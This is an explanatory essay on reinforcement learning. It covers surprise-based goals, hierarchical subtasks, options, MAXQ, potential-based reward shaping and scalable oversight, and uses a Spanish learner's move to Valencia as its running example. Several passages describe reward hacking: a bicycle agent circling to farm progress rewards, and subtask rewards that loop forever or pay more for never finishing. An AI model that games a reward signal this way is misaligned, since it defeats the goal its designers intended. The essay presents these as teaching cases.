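The subjective function is the expected sum of these errors, discounted like rewards:

U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Most of the terms cancel. The first error contains +γV̂₁, and the second, after discounting, contains −γV̂₁. If the estimates stay fixed while the agent adds up the errors, all that remains is

U = V − V̂

The agent is therefore drawn to goals that will go better than it expects. Since it might also want some things that hold no surprises, Gershman mixes the two, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

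αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

With invented values for a learner of Spanish, and α = 0.2, the formulas give the following.

| Goal | Actual value V | Her estimate V̂ | Surprise U | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lunch | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Settle a bill by telephone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Follow a stand-up comedian | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Pass the C2 exam next month | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.30 |

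She would choose the telephone call. As she gets used to making calls, V̂ rises towards V, the goal attracts her less, and she moves on to another. Lowering her standards on a bad day would gain her little, because a goal she is certain to reach brings no surprise. Keeping her expectations low would bring more surprises, but Gershman argues that an agent that slowed its own learning to get them would lose value, which the mixture also includes.

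However, an agent has no direct access to V. Its best guess is V̂, and if it knew how wrong that guess was, it would already have corrected it, so it would need a separate way to predict where its estimates are too low. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and people may not be good at this prediction either. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) had people invent goals for a ball-launching game and rate how difficult the goals were. Ratings given after playing rose slightly with the precision a goal required, but ratings given beforehand did not.

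An agent pursuing a life goal also risks being drawn away by something easier to improve at. Someone who has studied Spanish for five years improves slowly and predictably, while someone in their first term of pottery is often pleasantly surprised by their progress. An agent that followed U would therefore take up pottery. Switching like this may help it acquire many skills, but it makes a promise to move to Spain harder to keep.

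### Purposes, desires and set points

Robots that learn out of curiosity have a similar problem. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024), Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues warn that such a robot may spend its time on whatever surprises it and learn little that its owner needs. They propose to direct its curiosity by separating three things that a single reward function would combine.

The purpose is what the designer or user wants, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The desire is the robot's internal version of that purpose, which it should be able to carry from one kitchen to another. The goal is a concrete arrangement in a particular kitchen, such as bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, or apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. A desire the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged, is called a need, and one the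 robot learns from its user is called a mission.

Baldassarre and colleagues name two problems. The purpose-desire alignment problem is how to make the robot's desires match what the person wants. The purpose-goal grounding problem is how a robot in a new place can find the arrangements that satisfy a given desire.

Suppose the robot puts all the fruit into one large bowl. It may have learned to want a tidy table, in which case its desire is wrong and it will make similar mistakes in every kitchen. Or it may want sorted fruit but mistake the two halves of the bowl for two containers, in which case its belief about the bowl is wrong. The reward would be equally low in both cases, but the robot would need different corrections. The framework helps describe this difference, but it doesn't solve the alignment problem.

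Each robot in the framework also has a set point, a preferred region in the space of its desires. This is close to the theory of Juechems and Summerfield, in which getting closer to a set point is the reward. With several needs, the distance works as it does on a map. If x and y are how far a person falls short in two respects, one version is

d = √(x² + y²)

Suppose she is 3 units short on Spanish and 3 short on savings, so that d is about 4.24. Two units of Spanish would reduce d to 3.16, a reward of 1.08. One unit of each would reduce it to 2.83, a reward of 1.41, so she prefers the balanced option. If her savings were already on target, the two units of Spanish would earn a reward of 2. The value of a lesson therefore depends on what else she lacks, so a fixed number of points per lesson can't capture it.

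Set points suit goals that a person has to maintain. Under Gershman's U, someone who is fluent in Spanish has no reason to keep speaking it. Under the distance theory, a few years in an English-speaking office would leave her Spanish below the level she wants, and bringing it back up would be rewarding again.

The theory doesn't handle a rising standard as well. Suppose a dinner in Valencia improves her Spanish by 1 unit but also makes her realise how much she misses, so her set point rises by 2. She is now 4 units short instead of 3, so d rises from 4.24 to 5 and the reward for the dinner is −0.76. If she learned from this signal, she would start to avoid the dinners that taught her most. Measuring both states from the new set point would make the reward positive, since d would then fall from 5.83 to 5, but the formula alone doesn't determine which set point to use.

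### Goals and rewards in the hands of non-experts

If goals are the more natural form, people should find it easier to give a machine a goal than a reward. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with 30 people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI.

Half of the participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. For each video, they specified the behaviour once as a goal and once as a reward. They gave the goal by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and the reward by filling in a table of scores, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. The researchers compared the ticked facts with the correct list. For the rewards, they computed the behaviour that would score highest under each person's table and compared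 it with the behaviour in the video.

| Version of the test | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 15 people | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos show when a fact stops being true, 5 people | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Scores for facts alone, suitcase task only, 15 people | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Rani and colleagues had expected people to do better with goals than with rewards. In the main test people did much worse with goals, and in the two follow-up tests they did about equally well with both. Yet people strongly preferred goals. In the main test, they took an average of 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 seconds to specify a reward. Goals scored 9.4 and rewards 12.7 on a workload scale from 0 to 20, and 87% of participants found goals easier.

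The other 15 people in the main study saw either a goal or a table of reward scores and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards.

The samples are small and the tasks had only six or seven facts, so the percentages could change a good deal in a larger study. People's mistakes are more informative than the percentages. They often ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end of the video. They were describing a sequence of events, but the form accepted only a final state. The reward table let them give points for steps along the way.

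Goals in this study therefore lacked the temporal extension that Davidson and Gureckis ask for. In a program with "then", holding the suitcase would have been a valid step. The results are evidence against the idea that a plain list of end conditions is easier to get right than a reward, but they don't test the richer kind of goal. They may even support the case for richer goals, since people tried to express an order of events without being asked.

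### The number at the end

A defender of the reward hypothesis can point out that all of these proposals end in a number to maximise. The program for the throwing game returns a score. Davidson and colleagues require a scoring system, and they defend this by noting that any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement. Baldassarre and colleagues define a good robot as one with the highest average reward over the goals a user might set. The distance to a set point is also a number.

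There are also general ways to convert goals into rewards. Rani and colleagues show that any correct list of end conditions becomes a correct reward if the agent gets points only for ending the task when those conditions hold. Discounting then makes the agent finish as soon as it can. Gershman concedes that an agent that chooses its own goals is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a single fixed reward, if the state includes the agent's own condition.

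Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, follow Bowling and colleagues in treating a goal as a ranking of possible experiences, and regard maximising reward as only a special case. The disagreement is then again about whether people's goals satisfy the five axioms.

People may convert goals into rewards themselves. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) concludes from experiments and computer models that people learn efficiently by compressing complicated information about a goal into a stable reward function. For example, a player who has thrown a hundred balls can probably recognize a good throw without working through the rules. Participants who processed the rewards faster also tended to learn better, perhaps because they had more attention left for the task.

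So the reply is largely right about what drives learning at a given moment. The richer form adds a source for the reward numbers, which someone can go back to when the numbers stop making sense. If the throwing game moves to a room without a bin, the old scores are useless, but a player can change "bin" to "basket" in the program and get new ones. A robot that has kept the goal of sorting fruit can work out what to do with pears, even if it has never seen them before.

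The structure also makes learning easier. Gershman's single fixed reward exists in principle, but the agent would have to learn from a state that included everything about itself. An agent that chooses a goal first can ignore whatever is irrelevant to that goal until it chooses again. However, it may stick with a bad goal for too long, as people do.

Programs can also help one person understand another's goal. For a ball-launching game, Davidson and colleagues computed the score of every combination of 100 strengths and 360 angles under each of several goals. They could then estimate a player's goal by finding the one that made the player's shots most probable. This calculation uses only the scores, so a defender of rewards could do it too. But with programs, the result is a description such as "land the ball in the basket, with a bonus for breaking boxes" instead of a table of 36,000 numbers,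 so the player can confirm or correct it.

None of this yet works for a goal like living in Spanish. Davidson and colleagues left out games that required too much subjectivity, and they admit it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They suggest using a range of programs with different probabilities. For the learner, one program might count conversations with neighbours and another might count phone calls she handles without help. The program that seems closer to what she means would get more weight. If she later finds that she also wants to understand jokes, she can add a third program without changing the other two.

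## The view that a large goal should be split into rewarded subtasks

A learner who keeps one program for conversations and another for phone calls has begun to divide her goal. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides an agent's work similarly. A high-level policy picks a subtask, such as finding a flat in Valencia, and a low-level policy takes the individual steps. When the subtask ends, the high-level policy picks another.

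People work like this all the time. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), points out that a person moves muscles every few milliseconds while also deciding what to have for lunch and planning the next step in a career.

The main attraction of splitting a long-term goal is that credit for a late reward has to pass back through fewer decisions. In the simplest temporal-difference learning, a reward at the end of 1,000 daily steps takes 1,000 passes to affect the value of the first day. If the agent treats each month as one step, it takes about 33. Splitting also helps the agent explore. Someone who decided at random every minute whether to keep walking to the language school would rarely get there, but someone who committed to a whole lesson would find out what lessons are like.

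But a subtask needs a reward too, or at least a basis for choosing one way of doing it over another. Three classic designs handle this differently.

### Feudal learning

Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* arranges simple learning programs in a hierarchy, like lords and vassals. Each program above the bottom level sets a task for the one below by issuing a command, and determines whether that program is rewarded. Only the bottom program acts in the world. A program starts with no information about what its commands mean. It learns this from which behaviour is rewarded while each command is in force.

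Under a rule called reward hiding, a program earns its reward for doing what its manager ordered, whether or not this helps with a larger goal. Suppose the manager orders a phone call to the electricity company to get money back. The lower program earns the full reward for phoning, even if the call gets nowhere, but earns nothing if it sends an email instead, even if the email recovers the money. This lets the lower program become good at phone calls before the system has ever reached its overall goal.

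A manager learns how efficient a route its command produced, but only when the programs below it carried out the command, so a lucky accident doesn't make a bad command look good. Each manager also receives only as much detail about the world as its choices require.

Dayan and Hinton tested the design on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search of the current one. At first the system took longer to find the goal than Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state, because many of its moves didn't carry out any order. Later it did better, because it could send the agent straight to a distant part of the maze. The same thing happened after they moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either method, so the exact size of the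 advantage means little.

The design has drawbacks even in a maze. Each program has to learn to obey every command its manager might give, including useless ones. A manager that sees only large regions may also lack a detail it needs to make the right choice, which can make the problem insoluble.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the idea of an action to include a whole course of behaviour, which they called an option. An option o has three parts:

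- I, the set of states in which it can start
- π, the policy the agent follows while it runs
- β(s), the probability that it stops when the agent reaches state s

For a term of evening classes, the initiation set I contains the states in which a course has a free place. The policy π is to attend and do the homework, and the termination probability β is 0 during the term and 1 at the end.

To compare options, an agent needs to know what each one earns and where it leads. If an option lasts k steps, these are

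r(s, o) = the average of r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

p(s′ | s, o) = the sum over k of γᵏ × (the probability that o stops in s′ after k steps)

The value of a state is then the value of the best option available there:

V(s) = max over o of [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o)V(s′)]

The sum Σ runs over all the states s′ in which the option might stop. The equation is the ordinary value equation with a longer step. If a three-month course gives a reward of −1 each month and leads to a state with a value of 10, and γ is 0.9 per month, the value of taking the course is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58.

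*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes options as the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time. A single action is an option that lasts one step, so an agent can use the same equation to compare a term of classes with a phone call.

A programmer can write an option by hand, or an agent can learn one. A hand-written option needs no reward of its own. It collects the main task's rewards as it runs, and the level above receives their discounted sum. But if the agent has to learn the option, someone must decide what the option's policy should aim for.

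### MAXQ

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) has the programmer choose the subtasks and set them up like the subroutines of a computer program. For each subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends, which actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward that rates its possible endings. The pseudo-reward affects only how the agent learns the subtask and doesn't count towards the value of the whole task.

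That value comes from simple addition. If the agent is working on task i in state s and starts a smaller task a, then

V(i, s) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent receives during the smaller task, and C, the completion function, is the reward it receives afterwards while finishing the larger one. The agent can break down V(a, s) in the same way until it reaches a single action.

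Dietterich's example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. Every action gives a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger gives a reward of 20. The passenger is waiting one square north of the taxi and wants to go to a square seven squares from there.

| Part of the task | Points |
|---|---|
| Drive one square north | −1 |
| Finish driving to the passenger | 0 |
| Finish fetching the passenger by picking them up | −1 |
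| Finish the whole task: drive seven squares, let the passenger out, earn 20 | 12 |
| Value at the start | 10 |

Splitting the value like this reduces how much the agent has to learn. The total reward for driving to a given square is the same with or without a passenger, so the agent can learn once how to drive there and use the result for both fetching and delivering.

A poorly chosen pseudo-reward can lead an agent to complete a subtask optimally but do badly on the whole task. For example, a robot in the left of two rooms must reach a goal in the right one, losing 1 point per move. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. The programmer defines a subtask "leave the room" and gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0. If the robot starts 3 moves from the lower door and 5 from the upper, it takes the lower door because it is nearer, and loses 3 + 6 = 9 points instead of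 5 + 2 = 7.

Dietterich calls this result recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best given the policies of the smaller tasks below it. He accepts it because a subtask that ignores what comes next is easier to reuse. The programmer could correct the robot by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6, but the agent was supposed to learn these values itself. An algorithm can start with guesses and improve them, but it must relearn the subtasks repeatedly, which may take as long as learning the whole task without splitting it.

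A slightly worse definition can stop the robot from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the right-hand room's subtask is complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through the door. It then leaves the left-hand room to complete that room's subtask, and keeps moving between the rooms forever, completing a subtask each time. Dietterich reports that such mistakes were easy to make in his experiments.

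### Where subtasks come from

Dayan and Hinton divided their maze by hand, and Dietterich relied on the programmer to define the subtasks. For a goal such as living in Spain, a designer would like the agent to find the subtasks itself. Klissarov and colleagues group methods for doing this by whether the agent learns from its own experience, records of earlier behaviour, or a large model trained on other data.

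An agent that learns from its own experience can create subtasks by looking for bottlenecks, states that many routes have to pass through, and making each one a goal to reach. The standard example is the doorway between two rooms. For someone moving to Valencia, the first rented flat may be a bottleneck, because most ways of living there go through it. However, the agent needs enough experience to see which states different routes share. Most people move to Valencia only once, so they don't get enough experience to find the bottleneck this way.

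Another approach is to learn the options directly, without first searching for landmarks. The option-critic method starts with random options and gradually adjusts them, including their stopping rules, to raise the return on the main task. Nobody has to specify subtasks, but the options aren't guaranteed to be distinct or useful for other tasks.

A language model can propose subtasks before the agent has tried anything, because people have written a great deal about moving abroad. Klissarov and colleagues describe robots that use such a model to plan with meaningful skills, such as reaching the stairs and going down to the first floor, rather than motor commands. Their survey also covers models that give feedback on a skill, write its reward as code or serve as the policy themselves. The proposals are useful only as far as the written advice fits the case. A model would probably suggest opening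 a bank account and joining a conversation group, but is less likely to suggest a quarrel over a deposit.

Klissarov and colleagues warn that subtasks that don't fit the problem can make learning slower than having no subtasks at all, and this applies to all of these sources. For example, a skill for opening doors saves a robot a great deal of learning, but doesn't help with a sticking door that needs to be pushed and jiggled. Finding subtasks also takes time and computation, which is worthwhile only if the agent uses them often enough afterwards.

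### The shortest way to the doorway

Even a well-chosen subtask can do harm if it has the wrong reward. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in the left room and earns 1 point when it reaches a goal in the right room. It loses 1 point for every step it takes in a field between the start and the doorway. All other steps have a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

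The best route goes around the field and takes 18 steps. Its return is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. A route that crosses even one square of the field has a return below 0, because the penalty comes before the reward and is discounted less.

The doorway is a bottleneck, and reaching it is the obvious subtask. The usual way to reward this subtask is to subtract 1 point for every step until the agent arrives, and ignore the main task's rewards. The agent then learns the shortest path, which runs straight through the field.

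Sutton and colleagues gave a planning program accurate models of the four basic moves and added one option for reaching the doorway. Planning was much faster than with the moves alone when the option went around the field, but slower when the option took the shortest path. The planner still found the best route eventually, since it didn't have to use the bad option. But at every update it had to evaluate five possibilities instead of four, and the fifth was rarely part of a good route.

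The better option comes from what they call a reward-respecting subtask. While it runs, the agent receives the ordinary rewards of the main task, including the penalties. When it stops in state s, it also receives a stopping value:

z(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ − w)x(s)

Here v̂(s) is the estimated value of the state on the main task, and x(s) is a feature of the state that is 1 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere. The weight w is how much that feature currently adds to the estimated value, and w̄ is one of the highest values that w takes. The second term is the stopping bonus. It makes the doorway look as valuable as it does when w equals w̄, so that the agent already has a good way to get there when it needs one. Without the bonus, the subtask would be the same as the main task.

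In the example, the agent learned its option while all its estimates for the main task were still 0. With w̄ = 1, stopping in the doorway was therefore worth 1. The path around the field takes 12 steps and earns 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895. Any path across the field again earns less than 0.

The size of the bonus matters. With w̄ = 100, reaching the doorway in 12 steps earns 89.5 points, and each step saved adds about 0.9, nearly as much as the penalty for a step in the field. Saving enough steps therefore outweighs the penalties, and the agent went back to taking the shortest path. With w̄ = 10, its behaviour was in between, though planning was still faster than with the shortest path. With w̄ = 0.1, planning started quickly but fell behind later.

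A learner can make the same mistake with a flat in Valencia. If she rewards herself for signing a lease as soon as possible, the quickest way may be a room in a house full of English speakers, which she finds through an agency that deals in English. She reaches the doorway, but by a route that costs her a year of Spanish at home. If the search also counted the Spanish she would speak along the way and afterwards, she might accept three more weeks of looking. A subtask with a private reward can thus work against the goal it was meant to serve, even when the subtask is a necessary step. (Potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards for progress without changing which policy is best, avoids this, but a simple reward for reaching a subgoal generally isn't of that form.)

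A larger test gave more mixed evidence. Sutton and colleagues built four rooms with four doorways, in which a third of the moves went in the wrong direction. Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options. Options from the option-critic method did worst, although that method uses only the main task's reward. It had learned good behaviour along its usual routes but almost random behaviour elsewhere, so respecting the reward is not enough to make an option useful. Planning with single moves was slow at first but ended slightly ahead of every kind of option, though Sutton and colleagues think the difference may not be meaningful.

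These are small grids, and the researchers chose the doorways. In the long run, Sutton and colleagues want the agent to construct its own features, turn them into subtasks and keep whatever helps it plan. They call this design Oak, for "Options and Knowledge", and Sutton's company, Oak Lab, now uses the name.

### Finishing a subtask that no longer makes sense

Once an agent starts an option, it normally continues until the option's stopping rule is met. This commitment helps with exploration, but another subtask may become better partway through. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) work out how much performance the agent loses by committing. "Semi-Markov" refers to decisions that last a varying number of steps.

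Their example is a grid with a block in the middle, so the agent must take either the left or the right corridor. Each step carries a penalty of 1. The goal is 12 steps away by the left corridor and 14 by the right. The agent always chooses a subgoal five steps away and then walks towards it. Each corridor has a square near its start where the agent randomly jumps forward half the time. The jump covers two squares in the left corridor and the whole length of the right one.

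Neither jump saves any steps for an agent that finishes its subtasks. The left jump carries the agent one square past its subgoal, so it walks back to touch the subgoal before going on, and the trip takes 12 steps with or without the jump. The right jump carries it four squares past the subgoal, and it walks all the way back, so that trip always takes 14 steps. The agent therefore does best by going left.

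Now suppose the agent can choose a new subgoal after every step. On the left, it no longer walks back after a jump, so the trip takes 10 steps half the time and 12 the other half, or 11 on average. On the right, it takes one step to the jumping square, and if nothing happens, it steps off and on again. Each failed try takes 2 steps, and on average one try fails. From the far end of the corridor it needs 5 more steps, so the average is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8.

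| | Finishes every subtask | Can switch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that is best for finishing subtasks (goes left) | −12 | −11 |
| Policy that is best for switching (goes right) | −14 | −8 |

An agent that finishes every subtask during both training and acting gets −12, 4 points short of the best possible result. Letting it switch subtasks early after training recovers only 1 of those points. It can't recover the other 3 because it learned to choose subtasks on the assumption that it would have to finish them, so it never learned the benefit of going right. In the opposite mismatch, an agent that learned to rely on switching but has to finish every subtask gets −14.

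Letting the agent switch subtasks at every step from the start of training worked badly in Liu and Jing's experiments, because constant interruptions prevent the lower level from learning how its subtasks end. Liu and Jing recommend that the agent finish each subtask while gathering experience, but learn the high-level values as if it could switch at any step, and that it be allowed to do so once trained.

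They tried this in a four-room grid where a third of the moves could slip to a random neighbouring square. With eight options, ordinary training needed 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal. Allowing the same policies to switch reduced this to 23.4, and the recommended training reduced it to 16.8. For a simulated four-legged robot facing random disturbances, allowing switching alone raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%. The gain was small when little unexpected happened. Without the disturbances, the robot's success rate rose from 91.7% to 94.0%.

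Liu and Jing also prove that, with two levels, switching at every step does at least as well as any other schedule, provided the high-level policy is optimal for the schedule it was trained on. With more levels, this result can fail because a task in the middle may have a different reward from the task above it.

Someone taking a Spanish grammar course has good reason to switch to conversation practice if a talkative Spanish-speaking flatmate moves in halfway through. However, the proof assumes that the agent chooses well each time it reconsiders. If the learner undervalues the class whenever she is tired, reconsidering every evening gives her more chances to skip it. For her, committing to finish the term may be worth some missed opportunities.

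### Human feedback at two levels

Splitting a task could also help the people who judge it, since they can grade a phone call but not ten years of life in Valencia. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2024), Yan and Lipton asked whether someone who can reliably judge only short pieces of work can still train an agent to produce long ones.

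For a long argumentative essay, for example, a high-level policy chooses which argument to add next, and a low-level policy writes the passage. If the essay has 10 arguments of 200 words each, a human judge reads either a 200-word passage or a 10-point outline at a time, instead of all 2,000 words.

The writer of a passage has two aims, to write well and to make the argument that the outline calls for. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus κ to the judge's ratings:

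Reward for a passage = the sum of the ratings for its steps + κ if it ends up making the intended argument

If each step can earn at most 1 point, they set κ to at least twice the number of steps in the whole essay. For a 2,000-word essay with each word as a step, that is at least 4,000 points. Elegant phrasing therefore cannot make up for failing to make the argument, and that failure would also spoil the passages that build on it.

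A bonus this large would have sent the agent in the two-room example straight across the field. The bonus is safer here because the passage has a fixed length and the undiscounted bonus comes only at the end, so the writer gains nothing by getting there sooner. Yan and Lipton also assume that some way of writing the passage is certain to make the argument. The best policy therefore earns the bonus every time and chooses among successful passages by their ratings.

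How much feedback the system needs depends on the form the feedback takes. If the judge gives numerical ratings, it only needs to rate the passages. The sum of these ratings also serves as feedback to the high-level policy on its choice of argument, and the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards 0 as it writes more essays. Yan and Lipton prove that the shortfalls in separate passages add up rather than multiply.

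If the judge only says which of two passages is better, this may no longer work. She can rank two versions of the argument about cost and two versions of the argument about fairness, but those rankings don't show whether the essay should discuss cost or fairness, so she generally has to compare outlines as well.

A judge comparing outlines must imagine the finished passages. She could imagine them as the low-level policy would write them now, which requires keeping track of how well it writes. Or she could imagine every argument written perfectly, which is easier but may lead her to favour an ambitious outline that the policy can't yet carry out. In Yan and Lipton's analysis, if she assumes perfect writing, halving the part of the error that depends on passage comparisons takes about 16 times as many comparisons, against 4 times as many if she allows for the policy's present ability.

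The argument is a proof without experiments, and it treats an essay's quality as the sum of the quality of its parts. A judge who reads one passage at a time might not notice that the second and ninth passages tell the same anecdote. The parts of a life in Spain are even harder to separate. A month of clumsy conversations still gets a poor rating if its benefits appear only later, unless whoever set that month's subgoal already knew the conversations were worthwhile.

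Yan and Lipton do assume such knowledge. Their agent receives a function that turns each high-level choice into a definite subgoal, and they acknowledge that this function limits how good the result can be. They think people can supply the function for essays, because writers have long worked from outlines. A designer with several candidate functions could let the agent try them and keep the best, but the result will still be poor if all the candidates are.

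### What the top level has to supply

The other designs also depend on a reward for the main task. The taxi receives 20 points, and the two-room agent receives 1 point at the goal. Without such rewards, a feudal system could still learn to obey every command, but its top manager would have no basis for choosing one command over another. In a reward-respecting subtask, every ordinary reward and estimated value would be 0, so only the discounted bonus would remain and the agent would take the shortest path to the doorway after all.

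A designer who has no reward for the whole goal can reward a list of subtasks instead. This is often much easier for an open-ended goal, because many of its parts can be clearly completed. Anyone can check, for example, whether the learner has signed a lease or settled the electricity bill by phone. Rewarding these subtasks could train an agent to do them very well.

But someone has to decide what belongs on the list and how much each item counts. A woman in Valencia can have a flat, a bank account, a residence permit and a C2 diploma, and still spend her days working in English for a firm in Dublin. If she scores herself by the list, she has finished. She can see that dinner with the neighbours should come before another certificate only if she has some idea of the life the list was meant to lead to.

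## Can progress be rewarded without changing the goal?

The woman in Valencia could give herself points for whatever seems to bring her closer to the life she wants. Engineers do much the same with reward shaping, which can go wrong even if every bonus is for a step toward the goal.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to train an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, since it collected reward on part of each lap and lost none on the rest.

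*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each step between positions earns −1 point, and the final step to the goal earns 100. Riding straight to the goal from the first position earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

With a bonus of 3 points for each step forward between positions, the direct ride earns 106. But a step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses only 1, so the pair earns 1. Without discounting, a cyclist who goes back and forth for long enough can beat any score available at the goal. Charging 3 points for each step back fixes this. The direct ride still earns 106, but going forward and back loses 2.

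### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a theorem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. For moving from s to s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

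[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. After n steps, all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to 0. If it goes on forever, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards 0, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from that starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

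Klassen gives a proof by considering one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The bonuses change this return to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) depends only on the state, the actions keep their order. The same holds if the agent follows some other policy afterwards, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. This is useful because learning programs often don't reach the best policy.

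Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy score best in some environment. A different kind of bonus may still work if the designer knows the environment well, but otherwise there is no guarantee that it will.

### Three study blocks

A student must complete three study blocks. Each block subtracts 5 points for effort, and finishing the third adds 100. At any time she can choose a distraction instead, which adds 2 points but makes no progress. The discount factor is 0.9.

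Working backwards gives the value of each stage if she studies without a break:

- Before the third block: −5 + 100 = 95
- Before the second block: −5 + 0.9 × 95 = 80.5
- Before the first block: −5 + 0.9 × 80.5 = 67.45

Studying is clearly best, but a student who considers only the next reward will take the distraction, since 2 is more than −5. Suppose a teacher now uses the three values as potentials, with 0 for the end. At the start, the rewards become

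Study: −5 + 0.9 × 80.5 − 67.45 = 0

Distraction: 2 + 0.9 × 67.45 − 67.45 = −4.745

| Stage | Study, raw | Distraction, raw | Study, shaped | Distraction, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | −5 | 2 | 0 | −4.745 |
| Before block 2 | −5 | 2 | 0 | −6.05 |
| Before block 3 | 95 | 2 | 0 | −7.5 |

Even the most short-sighted student will now study. When the potential is the true value, the best action always has an average shaped reward of 0, and a worse action falls below 0 by exactly the long-run reward it loses. One distraction at the start, followed by steady work, has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 67.45 = 62.705, which is 4.745 less than the 67.45 for steady work throughout.

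The bonuses are 5 for each of the first two blocks and −95 for the third, so the last bonus cancels almost the whole prize at the moment the student wins it. Their discounted sum is 5 + 4.5 − 76.95 = −67.45, which equals −Φ(s₀), as the theorem requires.

Without that final settlement, even a bonus that favours no action can do harm. Suppose the teacher gives her 10 points per session, whether she studies or not. Studying straight through is now worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 105 = 94.55. Endless distraction earns her 12 points per session, for a discounted total of 12 / (1 − 0.9) = 120. She scores higher by never finishing, because the points stop when she finishes.

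### What bonuses do for a machine

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner who receives these bonuses makes the same updates as one who gets no bonuses but starts with value estimates based on the potentials. The bonuses therefore act as initial estimates, which experience can correct. The learner of Spanish in the earlier table, for example, would have valued her classes correctly from the first day if she had started with the values in the table's last row.

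A rough guess may be good enough. Klassen describes a test in which an agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. Ng and colleagues used the potential

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and t is an estimate of how many steps it needs to reach the final goal. If t is 40, the potential is −36 before the first flag and −28 after it, so each flag brings a bonus of about 8. This is a safe way to reward the items on a list, provided that a reward for the whole task already exists.

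*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and found that the robot learned only marginally faster with the potential-based kind. But those bonuses were much less sensitive to scale. If a designer sets an ordinary bonus too large, the robot may learn a different behaviour from the one intended.

OpenAI chose bonuses by hand for its agents in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Besides winning, it rewarded things like earning gold, killing opponents and destroying towers. An agent kept its reward for gold even if it later lost the gold, so these bonuses did not cancel out and the theorem's guarantee did not apply. OpenAI did subtract the opposing team's average reward from each agent's own, so that both teams couldn't gain by not fighting.

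To find out how much the bonuses helped, the team trained an agent for the one-against-one version of the game with a reward only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of semi-professional players, below the team's best agent with hand-tuned rewards. Rewarding wins alone therefore worked but required much more training, in a project whose five-player system went through 180 years of play per day. The team could also use imperfect bonuses because it could check them against match results, a check that an open-ended goal doesn't offer. If a new set of weights produced agents that hoarded gold, those agents would lose matches.

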